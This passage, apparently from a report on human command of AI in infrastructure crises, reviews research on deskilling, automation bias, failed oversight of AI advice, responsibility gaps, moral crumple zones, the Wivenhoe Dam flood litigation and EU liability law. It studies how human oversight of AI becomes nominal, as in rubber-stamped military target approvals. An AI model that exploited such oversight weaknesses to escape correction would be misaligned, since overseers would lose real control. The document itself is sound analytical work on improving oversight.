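Her intentions fit the role if she wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to everyone affected. Most supervisors presumably do, but their employer can give them conflicting incentives. If the company judges her partly on the cost of redispatch, she may hesitate to order it. Having to justify every override could make her more attentive, or discourage her from overriding the system at all.

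A staffing plan guarantees that someone is present, but not that they can command in a crisis. Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of human control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

### Why automation makes the hard cases harder

Automation can deprive a supervisor of the knowledge she needs. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest, including emergencies, to the operator. But automation also takes over the everyday work in which operators used to practise.

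Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described how operators lose skill and knowledge when they stop controlling a plant by hand. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects. Physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching a screen may control the plant like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching can't replace.

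An operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from automation in an emergency doesn't have that time, so she starts with less information than usual. She also needs more skill, because something is already wrong.

Operators watching an automated system may not notice when something goes wrong. Experiments from the 1940s onwards showed that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

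Some operators resist automation. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. To a manager this was a breach of procedure, but it may also have kept the operators in practice.

Bainbridge's argument rested on earlier studies and industrial experience with conventional automation. A later experiment with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator partly supports it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) found that the pilots could still scan their instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handled, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. For a grid operator, the equivalent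 would be working out what is happening, which matters more in a blackout than physically opening a breaker.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define a way to measure such a loss, which they call the skilling effect:

skilling effect = average outcome after the AI is taken away − average outcome if people had never had it

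A negative skilling effect means that people have become worse at working alone. In an invented example, operators who have never used AI choose correctly 80% of the time. Operators with AI choose correctly 90% of the time, but if they lose it after years of use, they choose correctly only 65% of the time. The skilling effect is 65% minus 80%, or −15 percentage points. Averaged over all decisions, the AI still improves accuracy if it is unavailable for less than 40% of them.

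The AI's benefit can disappear if it tends to be unavailable in a crisis. If a mistake made without the AI does 100 times as much harm as one on an ordinary day, the benefit is gone once the AI is missing for more than about 0.7% of decisions. A company that evaluates its AI on average performance could therefore miss the most important harm.

### Automation bias and overload

Automation bias can lead even a skilled operator to make two kinds of error while the AI is still running. The operator may miss a problem because the AI hasn't reported it, or carry out a wrong recommendation even though other evidence contradicts it.

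Professionals can make mistakes by trusting automated warnings. In *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), airline pilots in a simulator received a false engine-fire message while the other engine readings remained normal. The pilots shut down the engine, although they had said in a questionnaire that such a message alone would not be enough to establish that there was a fire. Many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown.

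Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to turn to other work when a system is highly reliable. Suppose an AI tool makes ten recommendations per shift and one in 1,000 is wrong. An operator who checks them all will find about one mistake every 100 shifts, and each check that finds nothing gives her another reason to skip the next.

In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems that the automation didn't report and to follow its incorrect instructions. This weakens the case for relying on a second person's approval of changes to an AI system's limits, unless that person checks the evidence separately.

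People can also trust automation too little and override correct advice. Trusting it too much or too little is harder to avoid in a crisis, because checking the advice takes time and attention. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with computer support because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

Alarms can demand attention just when an operator has the least to spare. More than 100 sounded in the first minutes at Three Mile Island, where the operators already had a misleading picture of the reactor. An AI system that explains itself in another window of text could make this worse.

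### An experiment in a simulated chemical plant

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtered alarms, on-screen procedures and AI advice help people deal with faults. In the study, 92 volunteers acted as operators of a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and the average age was 25. Some knew about control rooms, but the group was closer to new engineers than to professional operators.

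The experiment had four groups of 23. Group 1 had the standard alarms and paper procedures. Group 2 had less important alarms filtered out. Group 3 had the filtered alarms and on-screen procedures. Group 4 had everything Group 3 had, plus AI support that detected a fault early, explained its likely consequences and listed a few steps adapted to the situation. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a similar AI support panel on the same type of simulator, which also named the cause of a predicted failure before the alarm. Participants who accepted the panel's advice had to acknowledge it and then follow the steps.

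Everyone worked through three scenarios:

1. **Pressure control fails.** The automatic control of a methanol tank's pressure stops working, and the operator must adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand.
2. **The nitrogen supply fails.** The operator must switch to a backup that starts slowly, and meanwhile regulate a pump so that the tank's pressure doesn't fall too far.
3. **The reactor may overheat.** A fault in the cooling system sets off a flood of alarms. The operator can't repair it and must keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, until a colleague in the plant is assumed to have fixed it.

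The simulator recorded how fast participants reacted, how accurately they set the controls, how many alarms they triggered and whether they avoided failure. Amazu and colleagues analysed data from 87 people and compared each group with the next.

AI support helped in the first two scenarios. Group 4 reacted faster than group 3, restored the pressure sooner and triggered fewer alarms. In the second scenario, it also set the controls more accurately and had less serious consequences. The share of participants who failed did not differ significantly between the groups in either scenario.

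In the overheating scenario, group 4 acknowledged more alarms than group 3, but Amazu and colleagues found no other significant benefit from the AI. With 21 people in each of these groups, they could reliably detect only a large difference in failures, of roughly 40 percentage points, so they could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

Filtering the alarms brought the clearest improvement in the hardest scenario, where group 2 failed less often than group 1. This result is also uncertain, because Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between these two groups, and one or two would probably look significant by chance.

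They then built two statistical models that estimate the probability of success from a participant's group, the scenario and measures of behaviour.

| Group | Nitrogen failure, network model | Nitrogen failure, regression model | Overheating, network model | Overheating, regression model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: standard alarms, paper | 69% | 79% | 22% | 31% |
| 2: filtered alarms, paper | 87% | 84% | 52% | 38% |
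| 3: filtered alarms, screen | 86% | 87% | 36% | 43% |
| 4: filtered alarms, screen and AI | 91% | 89% | 31% | 45% |

The AI group ranked first in both models when the nitrogen supply failed. For the overheating reactor, filtered alarms with paper procedures ranked first in the network model, while AI ranked first in the regression model. Amazu and colleagues conclude that the simpler arrangement did best in the hardest scenario, but they never compared groups 2 and 4 directly, and their regression results contradict this conclusion.

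The models agree better on what accompanied failure. The scenario and the number of alarms were the strongest predictors, while reaction time was not a useful one. AI support that helps people act sooner therefore doesn't necessarily help them act correctly. When Amazu and colleagues added questionnaires, participants who felt overloaded or reported a poor grasp of the situation were also more likely to fail. The questionnaires can't show which came first, since failing a task could also make it feel more demanding.

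### Studies with professional operators

Professionals, not only students, can miss problems when the automation they rely on fails. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced air traffic controllers with a tool that warned of aircraft on conflicting paths. When the tool was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it missed a conflict, they were worse at detecting it than when they worked without the tool.

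*Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) found that controllers continually judge how far they can trust their colleagues, institutions and tools, and that this helps them manage everyday problems safely. A new AI system has to fit into these relationships. Controllers may know from experience which colleagues become careless under pressure, but they have no such experience with newly installed software.

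Leyli-abadi and colleagues leave open how much support tools such as GridOptions, a Dutch tool for managing power grid congestion, improve operators' decisions, learning and motivation. Operators have used GridOptions in a real control room, which shows that they can work with it but is not evidence that they would notice its mistakes in an emergency.

### Moral choices with advice from AI

Human-in-command also assumes that people contribute moral judgement of their own. *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) tested how easily AI advice changes that judgement. Participants considered versions of the trolley problem, in which sacrificing one person would save five. Before answering, they read a statement by ChatGPT arguing for or against the sacrifice.

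The chatbot's advice shifted participants' judgements towards the position it argued for, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Most still said they would have given the same answer without it. The chatbot had no consistent position, so participants were not deferring to a better moral judge.

The participants were ordinary people answering hypothetical questions online. A crisis director with professional duties and time to consult others might be harder to sway. But influence is likely in load shedding because the choice is close, the deadline is short and the software presents one district as the answer. If the director approves it, the record will show a human decision, even though the order in which the software presented the options may have determined the choice.

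A company could instead show the consequences for each district without a recommendation and ask the director to record a provisional choice first. The company could also use these records to see how often the AI changed people's minds.

### Green's criticism

Findings like these led the legal and technology scholar Ben Green to reject human oversight as the main safeguard for government algorithms. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and related documents that call for such oversight. He argues that these policies expect oversight that most research suggests people can't reliably perform.

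He thinks this leads to a second harm. Requiring oversight makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable, so an agency may adopt a tool it would otherwise have rejected. Similarly, an infrastructure company might install a poorly tested load-shedding system because it expects a supervisor to catch the system's mistakes.

Green proposes institutional oversight rather than banning algorithms or letting them decide alone. An agency would first have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without democratic approval.

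His criticism covers something narrower than human-in-command. By human oversight he means a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision, such as a judge considering a defendant's risk score. His own proposal is closer to setting an AI system's goals and limits in advance, or refusing to use it. His criticism therefore supports the original idea of human-in-command, in which society decides whether to use AI at all, but directly challenges command during the event.

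Courts and welfare offices also differ from control rooms. A judge may never learn that a risk score was wrong, whereas a grid operator often sees within minutes whether a line's load has fallen. Operators train in teams and on simulators, but they have less time than a judge, who can usually take an hour to think.

Sterz and colleagues describe research on human oversight as mixed overall, and they cite studies in which operators did identify errors made by automated systems. These findings do not undermine Green's strongest point, that whoever relies on human oversight should have to show that it works in that setting.

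### Which remedies have evidence

Simulator training has some measured benefits. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people managed a simulated process with a diagnostic aid. Those who had experienced the aid's failures during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though this didn't fully protect them from following bad advice. In the crew experiment by Skitka and colleagues, training about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed, but not the number of unannounced problems they missed.

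Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training must teach general strategies for solving problems. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then keep them in the control room for their intelligence. Instructors can still use simulators to present known faults that are new to the trainee.

Regular drills without the AI are mostly a proposal. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. The 747 experiment suggests the drills should include diagnosis and planning as well as manual control, but it didn't test a programme of drills. Practising without the AI's help on a real grid carries some risk, so a company might do it on quiet nights and keep the AI running in the background for comparison.

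Some displays show an operator the physical constraints of a system, such as how the energy entering a reactor balances the energy leaving it, instead of only separate readings. *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Nuclear Process Control* (Burns, Skraaning and colleagues, 2008) tested these displays with licensed operators in a full nuclear plant simulator. The displays improved the operators' awareness of the situation in scenarios that no procedure covered, mainly while they were detecting the problem. They did not improve awareness where procedures existed, and on some measures the operators did worse with the displays.

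This is among the most relevant evidence for human command, because it comes from professionals in situations that no procedure covered. But it is about awareness, and a person can understand a situation and still choose badly. Also, a display shows only the constraints its designers knew about.

AI can also test a person's plan instead of proposing one. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (1997), Smith, McCoy and Layton studied airline pilots and flight dispatchers using planning software that sometimes gave poor advice. An early recommendation from the software biased how the pilots and dispatchers assessed the situation and the alternatives. In *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support* (1999), Guerlain, Smith and colleagues tested software that let blood-bank technologists work through a case and commented when it detected a possible mistake.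 Technologists who received these comments made fewer errors than those who used the software without them.

The same approach could suit a control room, where an operator would enter a redispatch plan and the AI would warn her if it overloaded another line. She would stay in practice and would not fixate on the AI's first idea. She would also need more time, so the method fits the hours of a restoration better than the last few minutes before a line disconnects. It is promising but still a proposal for infrastructure crises, because the measurements come from other work.

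Other methods work only if the situation is familiar enough. Sterz and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the AI offers a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the AI acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, this made joint decisions more accurate. But the guarantee assumes that new cases resemble those used to set up the system, so it can fail in a situation the data doesn't cover.

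Job design has received less attention. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave participants in four workshops 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for two exercises with 41 student answers each. Many tried to check every answer, which left about 15 seconds for each, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. Based on the workshops, Faas and colleagues proposed interfaces that give people a clear role and a meaningful contribution, but they did not test whether these improve oversight.

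Gaube and colleagues also propose dividing the work of oversight. One person watches the AI in real time, developers look for patterns over days or weeks, and compliance staff check that the organisation follows the rules. A night supervisor would no longer be the only defence against an error that has been building up for months. The proposal would do little to help her with a fault that nobody has seen before and that she must deal with before morning.

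### From the simulator to a real crisis

Most of these experiments probably overstate how ready people are for a crisis. In the formaldehyde plant experiment, the fault began 60 seconds after the start, and the participants knew they were there to handle faults. A real supervisor may go years without a comparable event and then face one in the middle of a quiet night. Nobody in the experiment feared for a colleague's life or had to choose which district would lose its heating.

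Professional operators have advantages over students that partly offset this. They know their equipment and can call specialists, and a crisis that lasts for hours gives them time to use both. But they have had years to become used to reliable automation. Short experiments seldom capture the effect of such long exposure. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, mostly in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes with repeated use.

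The direction of the findings should carry over better than their size. Automation bias has appeared among students, pilots and air traffic controllers, so grid operators are probably susceptible too, but how often they would follow bad advice in a blackout is much less certain. AI support helped in the two easier formaldehyde scenarios, but none of the scenarios tested people with wrong advice, so those benefits are weak evidence about a crisis in which the AI is wrong about the plant.

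The evidence supports human command more strongly for slow decisions, such as how to share a shortage overnight, than for a lone supervisor who must catch a confident AI system's mistake within minutes. Companies can reduce this uncertainty by testing their own staff. A useful test would come without warning on a night shift, with an AI system that gives plausible but wrong advice and an instructor who knows the right answer. Establishing reliability would take many such tests, because even after 20 successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence).

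## Accountability for the decision

If a night supervisor misses an AI system's mistake, people will want someone to answer for it, even if she had too little time or information to catch it. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision afterwards and to bear its consequences. These duties can fall on different people, and dividing them fairly requires separating several kinds of responsibility.

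### Four kinds of responsibility

In the earlier example of rotating power cuts, phone masts failed while the AI stayed within every limit the crisis director had set. Suppose a resident died that night because nobody could call an ambulance.

| Kind of responsibility | Question | Who or what might carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | What helped to bring about the death? | The power shortage, the director's order, the switching software and the masts' small batteries |
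| Moral blame | Who acted wrongly without a good excuse? | Perhaps the software team, if it knew the tool had no data about phones and didn't tell the director |
| Legal liability | Who must pay compensation or a penalty? | Perhaps the grid company, or nobody |
| Duty to explain | Who must give an account of what happened and why? | The crisis director, on the company's behalf |

Software can cause harm, but only people and organisations can deserve blame, owe money or have a duty to explain. The director helped cause the death but may deserve no blame if nobody had mentioned the masts. The company may owe compensation even if none of its staff did anything wrong. The director should still explain why the limits protected hospitals but not phones, if only so that the next director doesn't repeat the omission.

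Treating all four as one causes a practical problem, because an operator who thinks an explanation amounts to a confession will explain as little as possible.

### The responsibility gap

Sharma and Pursiainen warn that handing operational decisions to autonomous systems blurs responsibility among designers, operators, infrastructure owners and the system itself. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias went further and argued that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible. His argument has three premises (1, 2 and 4) and two conclusions (3 and 5):

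1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or control.
3. The maker and the operator are therefore not responsible for that behaviour.
4. The machine can't be responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible for the resulting harm.

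Matthias thought that society must either give up such machines or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility don't cover them. Danaher, who wants to delegate some tragic choices to machines, thinks this gap in responsibility is sometimes welcome.

An owner can partly control whether the second premise holds. A grid company can stop a model from learning after installation, test that fixed version and restrict what it may do. This makes the model more predictable, but even a fixed model can give a strange output for an unfamiliar input.

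The first premise is the weakest, because people are often responsible for risks they chose to take, even if they couldn't predict the particular result. A company that lets AI operate breakers knows that the AI will sometimes open the wrong one, even though it can't know which one or when, so it can be responsible for accepting that risk and for the precautions it took. Similarly, employers often have to pay for harm caused by employees whose behaviour they could not fully predict.

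The people who design, deploy and command an AI system don't all carry the same kind of responsibility. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, the management scholar Michael Santoro argues that accountability for a military AI system extends to everyone in the chain but differs by role. He distinguishes an engineer who followed established protocols in good faith from one who ignored known failures, and a buyer who evaluated the system rigorously from one who did not. He points out that military law already distinguishes mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing.

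Tracing doesn't always lead to someone who is to blame. A developer may disclose a system's weaknesses, the owner may install sensible checks, and the commander and operator may both do their jobs well, yet someone still dies. This can also happen without AI, as when a storm brings down a well-maintained power line. The law can still make someone pay compensation, and the company can still owe the family an explanation. The remaining gap is in moral blame, and it is narrower than the one Matthias described. In practice, a company may more often find that several people are partly to blame and each can point to another.

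### The moral crumple zone

People can also blame someone who had little control, as the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island, where the control panel had misled the operators.

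A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is a closer case because trained software was driving the car. Uber's test vehicle detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever its own software was driving. The safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some blame because she had some control and failed to use it. But federal investigators criticised Uber for inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers, and the criminal case did not address those failures.

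Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, calls a soldier in a moral crumple zone a "cooked apple". Such a soldier is sane and well-meaning, but has lost the awareness and the ability to act needed for responsibility because their role in a complex system has been diminished.

Blame also affects operators' decisions. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) explains that, in military systems that recommend targets, an operator who overrides the AI and turns out to be wrong faces personal blame, while one who accepts bad advice can blame the AI. Accepting the advice is therefore safer for the operator's career, even when the evidence favours an override.

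An organisation can make this worse by demanding speed. Amoroso and colleagues discuss press reports, based on anonymous sources, about AI that the Israeli military used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target, and another felt judged by how many targets the team produced. If these accounts are accurate, superiors kept the appearance of human approval while removing the time needed for real judgement. An infrastructure company could do the same by giving one operator hundreds of switching orders to approve in a shift.

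Human-in-command can reduce this problem because it moves attention from the operator who pressed a button to the people who set the terms. It can also create a more senior crumple zone. A crisis director who approves a supplier's default limits an hour into a blackout may not understand them, but the company could still say that a person was in command.

One safeguard is to apply the four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues after an event as well as before it. An investigator would ask what the director could have changed, what they knew, whether they were fit to decide, and what incentives the company had created. If someone else's choice left a condition unmet, that person should share the blame.

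### The Wivenhoe Dam flood

A flood in Queensland in January 2011 shows that responsibility can be hard to settle even without AI. Torrential rain fell around the Brisbane River, and the operators of Wivenhoe Dam eventually had to release large volumes of water to protect the dam. This water combined with the flow from swollen tributaries downstream and flooded large areas of Brisbane and Ipswich. Four engineers decided when to open the gates, using weather forecasts, a conventional flood model and an 86-page manual.

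#### What the manual required

The New South Wales Court of Appeal's *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021) explains that the dam served both to store drinking water, which favours a full reservoir, and to hold back floods, which favours an empty one. The compromise was a normal full level of 67 metres, with the space above it reserved for floodwater.

The manual ranked five aims for the engineers, from most to least important: keeping the dam from failing, protecting urban areas, limiting disruption to rural life, ending the flood with a full reservoir, and protecting plants and animals along the river. The engineers applied this ranking by predicting how high the water in the dam would rise.

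| Strategy | Predicted peak level | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | Below 68.5 metres | Keep rural bridges downstream open |
| W2 and W3 | 68.5 to 74 metres | Move from protecting the bridges (W2) to protecting urban areas (W3) |
| W4 | Above 74 metres | Prevent the dam from failing |

The predictions had to use the best available rain forecasts, but the engineers needed professional judgement to interpret them and to decide how much water to release within a strategy. If they wanted to depart from the manual, the senior engineer had to try to contact the chair of Seqwater, the company that owned the dam, and the head of a government department. Nobody did so during the flood.

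#### Whose losses the engineers traded

By eight in the morning on 8 January, the water had passed 68.5 metres. The engineers kept releases at roughly 1,300 cubic metres per second until the evening of 9 January so that two major bridges could stay open. Larger releases would certainly have closed the bridges and disrupted rural communities, but holding back water used up storage space and increased the risk of a flood in the cities. The engineers were therefore choosing between a small but certain loss for rural communities and the risk of a large loss for people in the cities.

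On 11 January, inflow to the dam peaked at more than 11,500 cubic metres per second, and the engineers could no longer hold enough of the water back. The flow at Moggill, a measuring point just upstream of the urban areas, reached about 10,700. Even with no releases from the dam, it would have reached about 5,400, still above the 4,000 at which urban damage began.

#### The trial court's finding of negligence

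A flooded sporting goods shop in Brisbane sued Seqwater, the state of Queensland and SunWater, a company that supplied flood management services. The shop represented about 6,870 people and businesses. The legal journal Hearsay suggests the case went to a court in New South Wales because Queensland had no class action law at the time.

The Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Judgment Summary* (2019) records that all three defendants lost. The judge found that the engineers had not followed the manual's rules on using rain forecasts and had failed to put the cities ahead of the bridges. If they had released more water earlier, they would have had more space for the heaviest rain. He regarded these as "systemic failures" to apply a manual that the engineers had drafted themselves, rather than understandable mistakes made under pressure.

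The court also had to separate the damage the engineers caused from the damage the rain would have caused anyway. In two simulations of better dam operation, the flow at Moggill still peaked at about 8,300 cubic metres per second. On those simulations, the owner of a flooded house had a claim for the flooding itself only if the house would have stayed dry at that flow.

The judge assigned 50% of the liability to Seqwater, 30% to SunWater and 20% to the state. *Seqwater decision to be reviewed for potential High Court appeal* (Neilson, 2021) reports that SunWater and the state settled and agreed to pay their shares of almost 900 million Australian dollars. Seqwater appealed.

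#### Why the appeal court reversed it

Much of the dispute turned on how to predict the water level. The trial judge had read the manual as requiring the engineers to assume that they would release no water during the forecast period. The New South Wales Court of Appeal rejected this reading, and the difference was large. A release of 1,300 cubic metres per second adds up over a day to:

1,300 × 60 × 60 × 24 ≈ 112 million cubic metres

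With the dam at 68.5 metres, that is almost another metre of water. Over a four-day forecast, it is about 450 million cubic metres, or roughly 60% of the space between 68.5 and 74 metres. Leaving out the releases could make a moderate flood look like one that called for W3 or W4. Without the assumption of no releases, the evidence didn't establish that a competent engineer had to choose a higher strategy between 6 and 9 January.

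The appeal court also applied a standard more favourable to Seqwater. Under Queensland law, a public authority is liable for how it exercises its functions only if its conduct was so unreasonable that no such authority could properly consider it reasonable. No witness had given evidence about what other dam operators would have thought. The four experienced engineers had also worked by consensus, and Seqwater's two had followed the strategy of the senior engineer, a SunWater employee.

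Although it reversed the ruling, the appeal court agreed with the trial judge that the engineers had to take rain forecasts into account. Terry Malone, one of Seqwater's engineers, had conceded at trial that by 11 a.m. on 9 January the only reasonable decision was to release more water. The appeal judges accepted this but found that waiting for a meeting of all the engineers that afternoon did not meet the stricter test for liability.

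The appeal also left open whether the senior engineer had been negligent, because his employer had already settled. Seqwater was answerable as an employer only for its own two engineers. It could therefore avoid liability as the dam's owner partly because its staff had followed someone employed by another organisation. This is close to a responsibility gap, and it arose from contracts and legal standards rather than from a learning machine.

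#### If AI had recommended the releases

Suppose that on the morning of 8 January an AI system had recommended releasing 2,000 cubic metres per second and closing both bridges. The engineers could have followed or overridden the recommendation, and the heavy rain might or might not have come.

| Engineers' decision | Heavy rain comes | Heavy rain misses |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI | The flood is smaller, but people can't see the damage they avoided | Rural residents lose their bridges for nothing, and the engineers can blame the AI |
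| Override the AI | The city floods, and the log shows a warning that the engineers rejected | The bridges stay open, and few people ask about the override |

The engineers would face the greatest personal danger if they overrode the AI and the rain came, an asymmetry Amoroso and colleagues describe. A fair review would judge the override by the forecasts available on 8 January. The appeal court similarly refused to judge the real engineers by what everyone knew after the flood.

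The AI's designers would also have had to decide how to interpret the manual before the rain began. If they had programmed the software to assume no releases, it would have recommended higher strategies, and the two courts would have disagreed about whether it was working correctly. A programmer could have made this choice without realising that it affected who would be flooded.

The appeal court counted the consensus of four experienced engineers in Seqwater's favour. Their agreement would also have meant less if all four had been looking at the same recommendation, because they might only have shared its error. Comparing following well-tested software to following a senior engineer would have been a weak argument for Seqwater, because the manual gave the senior engineer authority over strategy and his employer could be liable for his mistakes.

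AI could have made accountability easier in one respect. By the time of the trial, Malone couldn't remember how he had interpreted the manual during the flood. A log of the forecasts, assumptions and rejected options would have provided some of the missing information, but not his reasons, unless someone had asked him for them.

### Responsibility accepted in advance

If the people on duty may lack the time to be responsible, a commander could accept responsibility before the event. For military systems, Devitt proposes an advance control directive, a document in which a commander authorises defined machine behaviour for a period when people can't usefully intervene. The machine may act too fast for them, act too slowly for anyone to stay attentive, or be out of contact. Her less controversial examples include automatic defences against cyberattacks and robots that look for trapped miners.

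The proposal is based on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Such a directive carries more legal weight if the patient was well informed and discussed it repeatedly with doctors. A commander would similarly work through scenarios with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. A simulator would slow down a fast machine, or speed up a slow one, until the commander could follow the machine's decisions.

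The signed directive would describe the machine and the conditions it works in. It would list the authorised missions, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, the safety procedures, and the records needed for a later review. It would also separate the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander authorised.

A grid company could adapt this for load shedding. Its directive might authorise the AI to rotate power cuts for up to 12 hours after a generation failure, within the crisis director's limits on cuts to hospitals and on the length of each cut. The director's signature would then mean that they had seen the AI apply those limits in simulation, including cases where it did badly.

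#### Events that nobody foresaw

A directive is least convincing when events are unexpected, which is when people most want human command. Devitt accepts that people aren't morally responsible for outcomes they could not have foreseen, and signing a directive doesn't change what they could foresee. How much the directive covers depends on which part of the event was unexpected.

If the director authorised cuts after considering the harm they would do to people at home, responsibility for that harm doesn't depend on whether a storm or an unforeseen software fault caused the shortage.

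Accountability is harder to assign when the harm was unforeseen. The director who signed the load-shedding limits had not thought of phone masts, but could have known that long power cuts cause harm that nobody has listed. The director would then have to answer for how thoroughly the company had looked for such harm. If a telecoms engineer would have spotted the problem quickly, failing to consult one is a reason for blame. If no expert could reasonably have predicted the harm, blaming the director would be unfair.

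Some events match none of the scenarios in the directive. In Devitt's proposal, the machine compares its situation with those scenarios, but an AI system may not recognise that a situation is new. A directive can instruct the machine to fall back to a safe state or call a person in such cases, and the commander can be responsible for choosing that instruction. But the directive can't count as informed consent to whatever the machine does if it fails to recognise that the situation is new.

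Devitt also cites evidence from medicine that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because decisions near the end of life change rapidly with a patient's condition. She suggests that machines may be better suited to directives because people can limit a machine's functions and the machine can't revoke an agreement. This advantage is doubtful in an unforeseen event, because a doctor can at least notice that a directive no longer fits.

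Santoro, writing for the Modern War Institute, defends deciding in advance how to handle new situations. If a situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, he asks, why would a single operator under extreme pressure do better? He concludes that rules set beforehand matter most when individual intuition is least reliable. This argument is persuasive when an operator has seconds to act and no more information than the machine, but less so during a night of power cuts, when a director has time to call the phone company and learn something the machine has no data on.

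The Wivenhoe manual resembled an advance directive in that the engineers who had to apply it had drafted it, and a senior official had approved it for five years. It was written for heavy rain, but two courts still disagreed about how to predict a water level. A directive for rarer events would probably be open to more dispute.

The law can go further than morality. A company could promise to pay for any harm its AI does under a directive, foreseen or not, and a commander could promise to explain the harm. Under a related rule in Queensland law, a dam owner who follows an approved flood manual honestly and without negligence is not liable, and any liability passes to the state. This rule would have achieved little in the Wivenhoe case because the claim depended on negligence. If Seqwater had not been negligent, there was no liability to pass on.

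### Liability law in December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

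Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, a court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The manufacturer can be liable for defects that arise later through updates or learning, as long as the product remains under its control. A company that develops software for its own use, such as a grid operator that builds its own tools, also counts as a manufacturer.

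The directive leaves much of the harm from an infrastructure failure uncovered. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to private property or loss of private data, plus the losses that follow from these. The shop that led the Wivenhoe case could not have claimed under it. A manufacturer can also usually escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries may restrict this defence. The directive may therefore not cover some unforeseen failures.

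Ethical trade-offs are an even harder case for product law. Suppose load-shedding software correctly applies the weights its owner chose, and a resident on a ventilator loses power and dies. The software worked as intended, so it may not have been defective. The family's complaint is about the weights, so they need a claim against the people or organisation that chose them.

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have helped with some claims of this kind. It covered fault-based claims, including those against organisations that use AI. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

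Claims against a negligent grid or water company therefore still depend mainly on national law, which may protect public bodies, as Queensland's lower standard for public authorities does. The Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that the grid operator ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which shields government bodies from most lawsuits. Such rules can be reasonable, since fear of a lawsuit might delay a power cut needed to prevent a total blackout. But where people can't sue, a public explanation may be the only accountability they get.

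### A division of duties and records

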